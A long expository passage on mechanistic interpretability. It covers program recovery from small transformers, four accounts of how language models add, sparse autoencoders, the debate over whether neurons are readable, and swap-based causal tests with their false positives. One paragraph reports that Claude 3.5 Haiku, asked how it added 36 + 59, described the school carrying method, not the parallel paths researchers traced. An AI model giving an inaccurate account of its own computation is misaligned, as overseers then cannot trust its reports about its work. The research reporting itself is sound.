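The first line gives the proportions of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers, and the function `f` compares them. Every string has exactly one start marker, so the marker's share equals the share of a single bracket. After `(()`, the shares are 2/4 for opening brackets, 1/4 for closing brackets and 1/4 for the marker. The difference between the bracket shares equals the marker's share, so the depth is 1. The program allows an opening bracket if the depth is below 4, a closing bracket if it is above 0, and the end of the string if it is 0.

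Networks trained on depths of two and twelve gave slightly more complicated versions of the same program. All three networks generalised to strings about three times as long as those in training. Altabaa and colleagues had found no such generalisation at depth four, but they required networks to generalise to strings eight times the training length.

This program computes the depth but does not record whether it was ever negative. Recording that was unnecessary because every input was the beginning of a properly nested string. Applied to `)(`, the rule would accept it, just as the counting rule does. To find out whether the network checks nesting in arbitrary strings, an investigator would have to recover the program again on inputs that include invalid strings.

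### How often the method succeeds

Huang and colleagues tried 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. They trained the networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and required the programs to match the networks on strings of up to 150.

| | Generalised to longer strings, recovered | Generalised, not recovered | Did not generalise, not recovered |
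|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 | 5 | 3 |

This brings the total to 17 of 28 tasks. The method succeeded on 22 of 48 individual networks. Eleven of the 48 were snapshots from partway through training, and only one of those yielded a program. The method therefore reveals little about how these algorithms form, whereas Nanda's group could follow their algorithm through training once they knew what to look for.

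To see whether the random seed matters, Huang and colleagues also trained ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks on which some network had generalised.

| Task | Generalised | Recovered | Different circuits | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Majority of bits | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated symbols | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
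| Copying backwards | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the two simplest tasks, every seed led to the same program even though the circuits differed. This is stronger evidence of a shared algorithm than the parity networks of He and colleagues provide, because it compares the steps and not just the number of units. The programs for the copying tasks varied more. Some may be equivalent at a coarser level, but the networks used at least two distinct methods for copying without repeated pairs. One stores triples of symbols in an MLP, and the other uses only attention.

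The 90% criterion compares the program's outputs with the network's on random strings. It is more than a behavioural test because the program comes from the network's own weights, so a match shows that the remaining parts are enough to produce the behaviour. But the method also trains new constants and refits some of the MLPs to improve the match, which could add something the network lacks. And if the program disagrees with the network on one string in ten, those may be the strings that would distinguish two rival rules.

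### What a failed recovery means

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures on networks that do not generalise to the networks themselves. They think these networks rely on a tangle of heuristics that no short program can express, so no method could extract one. They found some support for this when they left layer normalisation in place. Most of the networks that had failed still needed a large share of their connections to keep a 90% match, so the assumption about layer normalisation was not the only obstacle.

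The five languages in the middle column of the earlier table are evidence against reading every failure this way. The networks trained on them were perfect on strings of up to 150 symbols, but the method failed on all five because it could not replace layer normalisation with a constant. One of these networks had learned brackets nested at most three deep. The method recovered the programs for depths two, four and twelve, so depth three very likely has a short program too. Layer normalisation can amplify small differences, so the network may use it as a step in an algorithm that this version of RASP cannot express briefly. For another of the five, theory predicts failure because C-RASP cannot express the language, and the network's perfect score may reflect an easy test.

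A further experiment separates the two explanations more directly. Huang and colleagues took six networks that were almost perfect on strings of training length but failed on longer ones, and required the programs to match them only at training length. This produced programs for three of the six. The method had originally failed on these three because the programs also had to reproduce erratic behaviour on long strings, and a network can behave erratically there while following a simple rule elsewhere. For the other three, there was still almost no match once layer normalisation was replaced, so they may have no simple rule, or their rule may depend on that operation.

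The method's own settings matter less. For 10 of the 21 recovered networks that Huang and colleagues checked, every pruning run that met the 90% criterion gave the same program. For most of the other networks, the programs differed only in whether they included some connections.

Recovery failed on 11 tasks, but the network had generalised on five of them. A failed recovery is therefore weak evidence that a network will break on longer inputs, and designers should treat the algorithm as unknown when recovery fails.

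## Look for algorithms in language models

Language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text, and the components that perform addition also do many other things. Addition is still a good test of how far the results on small networks carry over to language models, because the answers are easy to check and schools teach a standard algorithm: add the digits column by column from the right, and carry. Four research groups looked for the algorithm that language models use, and none found the school algorithm. One reason may be that the Llama 3 models, which three of the groups studied, turn every number up to 999 into a single token and so never receive its digits separately.

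### Heuristics, a helix and parallel paths

In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues concluded that models do arithmetic with a large collection of simple rules. They used activation patching to find the circuits, then examined the most important MLP neurons one at a time. Each neuron responds to a pattern in the numbers and raises the logits of answers that fit it. For 36 + 59, one neuron might raise the logits of answers between 90 and 100, and another might raise those of answers that end in 5. Both raise the logit of 95, though neither computes the sum. When Nikankin's group switched off the neurons for one kind of rule, accuracy fell most on prompts where that rule applied.

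Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found more order in 2025. They fitted the vector that a model assigns to each number $a$ with a generalised *helix*, a line that winds around several circles at once:

$$a \;\mapsto\; C\,\Big[\,a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\,\Big]$$

The first entry grows with the number, and the position on each circle gives the number's remainder after division by $T$. The matrix $C$ maps these values to directions in the residual stream. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the model adds $a$ and $b$ with a version of the Clock algorithm, which some small networks use for modular addition. The model would rotate the point for $a$ on each circle by the angle for $b$.

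Also in 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. They replaced its MLP layers with a more readable approximation and mapped which parts of the approximation influenced the answer. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another computes that the sum ends in 5, because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together, these give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one instead of the two paths they had traced.

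### One adder for numbers and months

The fourth account comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. Language models place the months around a circle, with December next to January. The paper tested the natural guess that the model moves halfway round this circle, much as a small network adds modulo 12, and found that it was wrong.

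Feucht and colleagues first located the computation. For each variable, such as the starting month, they searched the residual stream for a small set of directions along which swapping activations between prompts changed the answer as a causal model predicts. For example, combining the offset from "two months after April" with the month from "six months after October" should give December. These swaps worked almost every time just before the MLP in layer 18, and about 80 percentage points less often just after it. Directions that held the answer appeared at the same point. So layer 18 combines the month and the offset, but they could not reliably find a circle of months at that position until layers 22 to 25.

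Feucht and colleagues distinguished between the two hypotheses by copying the model's internal state from one task into another. If the model were moving round a circle of 12 months, sums of 9 and 21 would look the same after layer 18, because both mean September. But when they copied the state at that layer into an ordinary addition prompt, the two sums produced different numbers. Copying from "six months after August" made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60% of copies from month questions gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and none made the model name a month. In the opposite direction, copying the state from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February. For months, this gave the predicted answer about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly.

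Even on questions the model got wrong, 63% of the swaps revealed the right sum. For example, the model fails on "twenty months after October", where the right sum is 30. When the offset is at most one full cycle, it correctly answers 82% of questions about months, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours. Most of its errors occur when the answer has to wrap round to the start of the cycle. It also can't do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24, so it may convert 14 to February by something closer to a lookup than to taking a remainder.

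Feucht and colleagues then examined how layer 18 adds. They used ordinary addition to train linear probes, which read a value off the activations as a weighted sum. The probes recovered the sum's position on circles of period 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These periods suit decimal numbers, but the model also uses them for months, weekdays and hours. When the researchers changed the position on the circles from 7 to 6 during "four months after March", the answer moved from July towards June. They had to enlarge the signal tenfold, which suggests that the rest of the network also carries some information about the sum.

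About 0.2% of the layer's MLP neurons, 28 in total, perform most of the computation. When Feucht and colleagues switched them off, accuracy on addition dropped from 95% to 24%. When they switched off all the other neurons in that MLP instead, accuracy was still 86%. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, so it can directly do the multiplication that the Clock requires. On the calendar tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one sum that responds to the starting point and another that responds to the offset.

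The neurons form clusters, one for each period. Within a cluster, their outputs add up to a vector that points to the sum's place on the circle with that period. For 18 + 4, the clusters with periods 5, 10 and 20 all point to 2, and the cluster with period 2 points to "even". As in the small networks, combining several circles helps distinguish neighbouring answers, which are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of period 100 but opposite each other on the circle of period 2. Switching off only the two neurons with period 2 made the model less likely to give the right answer and more likely to give one of its neighbours.

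The periods may also explain the answer of 114. All six divide 100 exactly, so 14 and 114 fall at the same point on every circle. Feucht and colleagues suspect that the model leaves out the hundreds place when it answers the calendar tasks, where sums are small.

### Whether the four accounts conflict

| Account | Models | How much it explains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of heuristics | Llama-3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | About 1.5% of neurons per layer reproduce most of the circuit's behaviour in the 8B model | How each neuron detects its pattern |
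| Rotation on a helix | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3.1-8B | Vectors rebuilt from the helix have much of the effect of the originals | How the model combines two helices |
| Approximate and exact paths | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Maps of this kind gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried, on all subjects | Why attention heads attend where they do, and whether the approximation matches the model |
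| Shared decimal adder | Llama-3.1-8B | 86% accuracy with 28 of the MLP neurons in layer 18 | How the model converts the sum to a month |

The shares in the table are not comparable. One measures how well part of a circuit can replace the whole circuit, another measures accuracy after removing neurons from a single layer, and Anthropic's share covers many tasks besides arithmetic.

The descriptions mostly fit together. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 looks like a heuristic on its own, but like part of a rotation when examined with the rest of its cluster. Anthropic's exact path, which finds the last digit, plays the same role as a circle with period 10. Its approximate path could correspond to the longer periods or to the part of the helix that grows with the number. This match is plausible, but nobody has shown that Claude contains these circles.

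Nikankin's group and Feucht and colleagues disagree about whether the model has a general method. A set of unrelated rules should fail wherever no rule applies, and would have no particular reason to work on months. The swaps between tasks favour a general method, at least in Llama-3.1-8B and for small sums. But accuracy with only the 28 neurons fell mainly when both numbers were large, so Feucht and colleagues probably missed some neurons with long periods. They also studied only one model and only forward additions. Nobody knows whether the model uses the same adder to find the month four months before July.

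Llama runs the intended algorithm if the designers want the model only to compute a sum and then look up the month, but not if they want it to do column addition with carrying. None of the four accounts guarantees correct answers on larger numbers, where column addition is most useful.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Researchers have also asked whether networks that predict sequences learn the process that generates them. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues introduced a test called an *inductive bias probe*. An inductive bias is a network's tendency to extend limited data in one way instead of another. The test assumes that some hidden state, such as the position on a game board, determines what can happen next. The investigator fine-tunes the network on many small datasets whose labels depend only on that state. If the network has organised its knowledge around the state,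 it should then give similar predictions for inputs that share a state and different predictions for inputs that don't.

Vafa's group trained a transformer on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The formula that best fitted the network's predictions made no physical sense, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. Networks trained on the board game Othello tended to treat two different boards alike when both allowed the same next moves.

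This is another example of the problem of rival algorithms. A planet's orbit is an ellipse, so a network can predict its path by extending a curve through earlier positions, as Johannes Kepler could before Newton explained the force. Training on positions alone does little to make the network calculate forces. But the probe measures how a network behaves after fine-tuning, and a network may compute a state internally without using it for a new task. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues recovered the Othello board from a transformer's activations, and changed its predicted moves by editing that representation. Such a network can represent the board and still rely only on which moves are legal when it learns a new task from a few examples.

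Ziming Liu and colleagues replied in 2026 that the failure on orbits depends on the design of the network. They had a transformer predict coordinates as continuous numbers instead of tokens, and trained it on slightly noisy histories. It then learned to fit ellipses. When they also limited its attention to the most recent positions, too few to fit a whole ellipse, it developed representations of the force. So a general-purpose transformer can learn something like Newton's account, but Liu's group got this result by choosing restrictions that suited the physics. That would be harder for designers who don't already know the process.

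### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Researchers know which variables to look for when they study addition, but not for most of what a language model does, so they would like a list of the concepts the model represents. Single neurons seemed a poor place to start because many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts, or *features*, than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Suppose a layer of two neurons represents three features, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, reading along its direction gives 1. Reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0. If the first two are active together, reading along either of their directions gives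 only 0.5. The arrangement therefore works well if features are rarely active at the same time.

Researchers at Anthropic observed this in a network that had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons, an experiment that Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains for general readers. The network gave 30 features a neuron each and dropped the rest when features were often active, but it represented more than 30 when they were rarely active.

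A *sparse autoencoder* tries to undo the packing. It is a second network that rebuilds the first network's activations $x$ from a long list of candidate features:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is, and $b$ is a constant vector. Training minimises the average of $L$. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second encourages the autoencoder to use few features at a time.

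*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features to Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Artificially raising a feature's activity changed the model's behaviour in ways that matched the feature's apparent meaning. These results were much better than many researchers had expected for a production model.

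However, the autoencoders left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained. In the largest one, about 65% of the features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, compared with 2% in an autoencoder with a million features. Templeton and colleagues also acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to check whether the features reflect the model's own computation. The usual summary scores can't establish this, because autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, can score about as well as those trained on fully trained models.

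Some users were disappointed on more practical grounds, because simpler methods often worked better. On AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in language models, sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines. *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of annotated rap lyrics about interpretability research, cites this result and complains that training an autoencoder is more art than science. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders after their features did worse than linear probes at recognising harmful requests in unfamiliar data. Sparse autoencoders can also make an algorithm harder to recover, because one of its steps may lie in the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

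### Are most neurons already readable?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this detour had been unnecessary. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, the interpretability company behind much of the work on months, had helped establish the case for superposition. He now thinks that he and others misread the evidence, and that researchers can study neurons directly.

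Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long treated it as proof that networks combine unrelated things, but Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. Others can test what this description predicts. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

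Cammarata attributes most of the remaining untidiness to what he calls *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron acquires related meanings as it develops. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each grouping therefore has a reason that an investigator can look for, whereas under superposition the meanings that share a neuron are unrelated, so an investigator learns little from the grouping.

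Cammarata supports this with an experiment on the architecture of InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained it with newer design features that help deep layers learn, keeping the same size and training data, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. This is evidence that the original was hard to interpret because its deep layers learned poorly, not because it had too few neurons. However, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports some evidence on the other side, since sparse autoencoders found features in the original network's early layers that were not apparent from single neurons.

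Cammarata gives preliminary figures for the "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. A pole is one of the two signs, positive or negative, that a neuron's activation can take. About 90% of the poles have one main job, around 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Because these figures count poles, a neuron with a different job at each pole could count as two successes. Cammarata also says that the shares depend on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and promises a companion paper with more detail.

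Cammarata's earlier project at OpenAI, in 2023, judged only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in GPT-2 XL, an older model. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL both times, and Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, now working with modern AI tools, finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons. The sampling error is only about four percentage points, but a different definition of "one main meaning" could change the figure much more.

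Some critics disagree with that definition. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, as calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda thinks that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. This is a serious objection, because a broad enough description can fit almost any collection of images or phrases. Researchers can answer it by writing down each description first and then measuring how well it predicts a neuron's activity on new inputs, including ones that should not activate the neuron.

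MIT Technology Review also covered the dispute. According to a summary of its report in *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on mathematical methods for explaining networks, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure refers to how much of a model's working anyone can explain, and Cammarata's 90% refers to the share of neurons with a recognisable theme, so the two conflict less directly than they seem to.

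Knowing what each neuron responds to does not show what algorithm the neurons carry out together. Nanda points out that a neuron for pointed objects could help carry out a harmful plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and neither label would reveal this. Cammarata expects this problem to shrink as researchers explain more neurons, since each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can be doing. But the circle of months, one of the most readable structures in Llama, suggested the wrong algorithm for calendar arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues exposed the error by swapping internal states between prompts.

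## Test the claimed algorithm by changing internal values

Swapping internal states between prompts showed that Llama does not do calendar arithmetic by moving around its circle of months. Such tests belong to *causal abstraction*, the theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated system. A claim that passes such a test may still be false, and since 2023 researchers have found several ways this can happen.

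### Predict the answer after a swap

The swaps work as they do in interchange intervention training, but here the investigator only compares the answers. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone claims that it computes $(a+b)+c$. The causal model has one intermediate variable, $S = a+b$, and outputs $S+c$. The alignment map specifies which part of the network's state supposedly holds $S$.

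Suppose the base input is $(1,2,3)$ and the source input is $(4,5,6)$. In the causal model, replacing the base's $S$, which is 3, with the source's, which is 9, gives $9+3=12$, where the 3 is the base's third number. The network should also answer 12 when the investigator copies the chosen part of its state from the source run into the base run. The investigator repeats this for many pairs of inputs.

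*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the network and the causal model agree after the swap. With $P$ for the set of pairs, and the same notation as for interchange training,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathrm{Swap}(\mathcal{N}, b, s, \Pi(S)) = \mathrm{Swap}(\mathcal{H}, b, s, S)\,\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise.

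Answers other than 12 are informative too. If the network still answers 6, the rest of the computation probably does not use that part of the state. An answer of 15 suggests that this part already holds the total, and 9 suggests that it holds only $a$ or only $b$. An answer of 12 is not decisive, because a network that computes $a+(b+c)$ and keeps $b+c$ in that place would also answer $1+11=12$. The source $(4,5,9)$ separates the two algorithms, because the claimed one predicts 12 and the alternative predicts 15.

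A score should also be compared with a baseline. If a variable has two equally common values, two random inputs share a value half the time, and the causal model predicts no change for those pairs. Swapping a part of the network that doesn't affect the output would therefore score at least 50%, provided the network answers the base inputs correctly.

### Distributed alignment search

The investigator often does not know where to make the swap, because a variable may be spread over many neurons. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for the place by gradient descent. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, describe the procedure. DAS rotates the base state $h_b$ and the source state $h_s$, swaps $k$ of the rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back:

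$$h' = R^\top\big[\,D R\, h_s + (I-D) R\, h_b\,\big]$$

Here $R$ is the rotation, $D$ keeps the $k$ coordinates that stand for the variable, and $I-D$ keeps the others. The base run then continues from $h'$. Training adjusts $R$ until the network's answers match the causal model's predictions on a set of training pairs. The network's weights stay fixed, unlike in interchange intervention training.

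When $k=1$, the search is for a single direction $v$ of length 1, and the swap moves the base along it:

$$h' = h_b + \big((h_s-h_b)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

DAS chooses $R$ by its effect on outputs, so it has a version of the problem it is meant to solve. Several maps may fit the training swaps, and some may have little to do with how the network normally works.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal scrubbing*, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, replaces each internal value with one from another input that should be equivalent under the claimed algorithm. For the base input $(1,2,3)$, the state that supposedly holds $a+b$ can come from a run on $(0,3,8)$ or $(2,1,7)$, because $a+b$ is 3 in all of them. If the claim is correct, the network should still answer 6. Scrubbing also replaces everything that should be irrelevant under the claim with values from random inputs,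 then measures how much of the network's performance remains.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) covers both DAS and causal scrubbing with one theory. DAS searches for the location of a variable, whereas the investigator has to specify it for scrubbing. DAS usually changes one variable and leaves the rest of the network as it was, so it can show that a value controls the answer but miss another pathway that also matters. Scrubbing randomises the other pathways, so it is more likely to reveal one the investigator missed.

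A claim that treats very few inputs as equivalent can easily pass scrubbing, because few replacements are then allowed. If each input is equivalent only to itself, nothing changes. Errors can also cancel out when the investigator looks only at average performance.

### A flexible map can fit any algorithm

DAS normally permits only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any algorithm for the task and any network that solves it, some one-to-one map gives the algorithm a perfect score on that network.

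The theorem assumes that the network solves the task and that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can. It also assumes that no layer loses information about the input, that in every layer each possible output is reachable from some state, and that the network has room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order. Sutter and colleagues argue that language models come close to meeting these conditions, except that some output layers have known limits on what they can express.

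The addition example shows why the result holds. After the swap between $(1,2,3)$ and $(4,5,6)$, the map only has to translate the mixed coordinates into some state from which the network outputs 12. Each input has its own state, so an unrestricted map can handle every pair of inputs separately. It can therefore act as a lookup table that contains the claimed algorithm, however the network computes its answers.

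The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They used reversible neural networks as nonlinear maps and first tested them on judging whether two pairs of objects are alike. For the natural algorithm, which checks each pair separately, rotations scored much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones. The nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly in every layer, and the most complex of them exceeded 80% on a network with random weights.

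They then tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". The claimed algorithm checks whether the giver is the person named first or second, and answers with the other name. The models with 31 million and 70 million parameters never learned this task. The largest model began to learn it after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout the model's training. The maps also scored 100% on untrained models of every size. This goes beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

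The claim that the network for judging pairs stores a copy of the first object was an exception, scoring about 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the network did contain this information, but the nonlinear map was too small to use it. A perfect map can therefore exist but be hard to train.

Restricting the map to linear functions helps. In the 410-million-parameter model, the score for linear maps roughly followed the model's own accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end of training. But the score was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may have learned part of the task. The restriction also excludes any variable the network stores nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps.

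Investigators can also test a map on new inputs. All the scores above came from pairs that the maps had not seen in training, but the names in those pairs had appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the map failed to generalise and the score was low. Investigators should therefore hold out some of the values in the pairs, as well as whole pairs. The swaps between months and ordinary addition in Llama were a demanding test of this kind, because the copied state had to work in a different task.

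### Compare with an untrained network

If an explanation fits a network with random weights just as well, it is probably not describing something the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had not corrected for the many comparisons they made, which was common at the time.

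The paper shows a similar effect in a randomly initialised version of the language model BERT. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some directions in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive. Correcting for multiple comparisons would probably remove those correlations, but a simple probe also predicted the sentiment with better than trivial accuracy, which the correction does not address. A random network can preserve information about its input without computing anything useful from it.

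The remedy is to repeat the entire analysis, including the search for a map, on several untrained copies of the network. If $m$ of $B$ copies score at least as high as the trained network, a standard test gives

$$p = \frac{m+1}{B+1}$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is $1/21$, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The eight-layer map would fail this test on the sentences about Mary and John because untrained models score as well as trained ones.

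Full randomisation is a weak control because it destroys everything the network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore also recommends milder controls, such as randomising one block of layers, shuffling the labels or using a checkpoint from partway through training. For the 410-million-parameter model, a good control would be a checkpoint from shortly before step 3,000, when the model had learned a lot about English but could not yet do the task. Several of these controls take no more compute than a single run of the model, and none requires retraining it.

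Even a result that beats every control would not show which algorithm the network learned. For example, a network that has learned to count brackets and one that has learned to check nesting will both differ from an untrained network.

### The interpretability illusion

A swap along a single direction can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output:

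$$x \;\mapsto\; (h_1,h_2,h_3) = (x,\,0,\,x) \;\mapsto\; 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero. With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, swapping $h_3$ changes the output to 5, as expected. But swapping along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which does not involve $h_3$, also changes the output to 5, because the state goes from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$ and $2\cdot2+1=5$. This swap uses the difference between the inputs in the first unit to activate the second, which is never active when the network runs normally.

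Many directions in a transformer's MLP activations cannot affect the layer's output. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so this is true of at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its neuron space. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that encodes which of two names comes first. They searched the layer 8 MLP, where an earlier analysis had found no significant contribution to the task, and the residual stream after it. They then removed the part of each direction that cannot affect later computation.

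| What they swapped | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, unreadable part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, unreadable part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

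A reduction of 100% would mean that the model gives both names the same probability. Removing each direction's unreadable part eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect but almost none of the residual-stream direction's. Makelov and colleagues conclude that only the residual-stream direction faithfully represents the order of the names.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied the same check to the tiny network. They chose the direction $(0,0,1)$, which everyone agrees carries the signal. It is the sum of $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, which has no effect on the output, and $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Swapping only the second part changed the output from 1 to 1.8, rather than to 5, so the check rejected a good direction. Wu and colleagues argue that real representations will often include parts that have no effect on later layers, and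 that this does not make them illusions.

Their calculation depends on leaving $(0,0.4,0.2)$ at its original length. If it is rescaled to length 1, as a swap along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 and the check accepts the direction. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to increase the loss, but it reduces it. The rescaled check also accepts $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, because the output of this network depends on only one direction. So the check cannot settle the dispute with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction between the suspicious direction and the ordinary one artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden units turns the first into the second.

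Wu and colleagues argue that the search in GPT-2 failed, since the direction it found changes only 4.2% of answers. In their earlier work they had seen scores of around 85%, even on inputs from outside the training distribution. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the shift in preference because several components usually contribute to the same task, and a component that produces half of the shift is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. By the usual standard, though, Wu and colleagues are right that nobody should cite 4.2% as evidence of an algorithm.

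A simpler warning sign in the table is that swapping the whole MLP layer had no useful effect, even though that swap includes the direction that seemed to work. Similarly, swapping both $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the tiny network leaves the output at 1. The component may contain two real signals that normally cancel, but Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that so many MLP layers would contain such pairs. Comparing the effect of swapping a direction with that of swapping its whole component is therefore an easy check, though not a conclusive one.

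### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a broader class of false positives, which can score highly and need not involve unread parts of the network. They begin by imagining a language model that makes verbs agree in number with their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". They then add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the model's output stays the same on every input. Yet the right swap of internal values can make gender appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

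For example, suppose the new neuron has the value −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman". Suppose also that the direction controlling the verb has the value −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Both subjects are singular, so their states are $(-2,-1)$ and $(2,-1)$. A swap along the line at 45 degrees to both axes moves the base by $(2,2)$:

$$(-2,-1) + (2,2) = (0,1)$$

The second value is now 1, so the model continues "the man" with "are". The alignment map has connected two signals that are separate in the model. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*. It combines a *discriminative direction*, which separates the inputs, with a *steering direction*, which changes the output.

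No one has to add the neuron in practice, because a language model already represents gender to choose between "he" and "she". Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can join two such directions and pass every swap in the test. The proof requires the inputs to form two well-separated groups along the discriminative direction, with so little spread within each group that swaps between its members do not change the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions, so restricting the map to linear functions does not rule out parasites.

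One test for parasites in real models gave DAS slightly more freedom than usual. Its map rotates the whole state and then applies any invertible linear function to two of the coordinates. Across many layers of Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, this map made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone had a weaker effect. English has no such rule, and the model does not follow one, so the result was a deliberate false positive.

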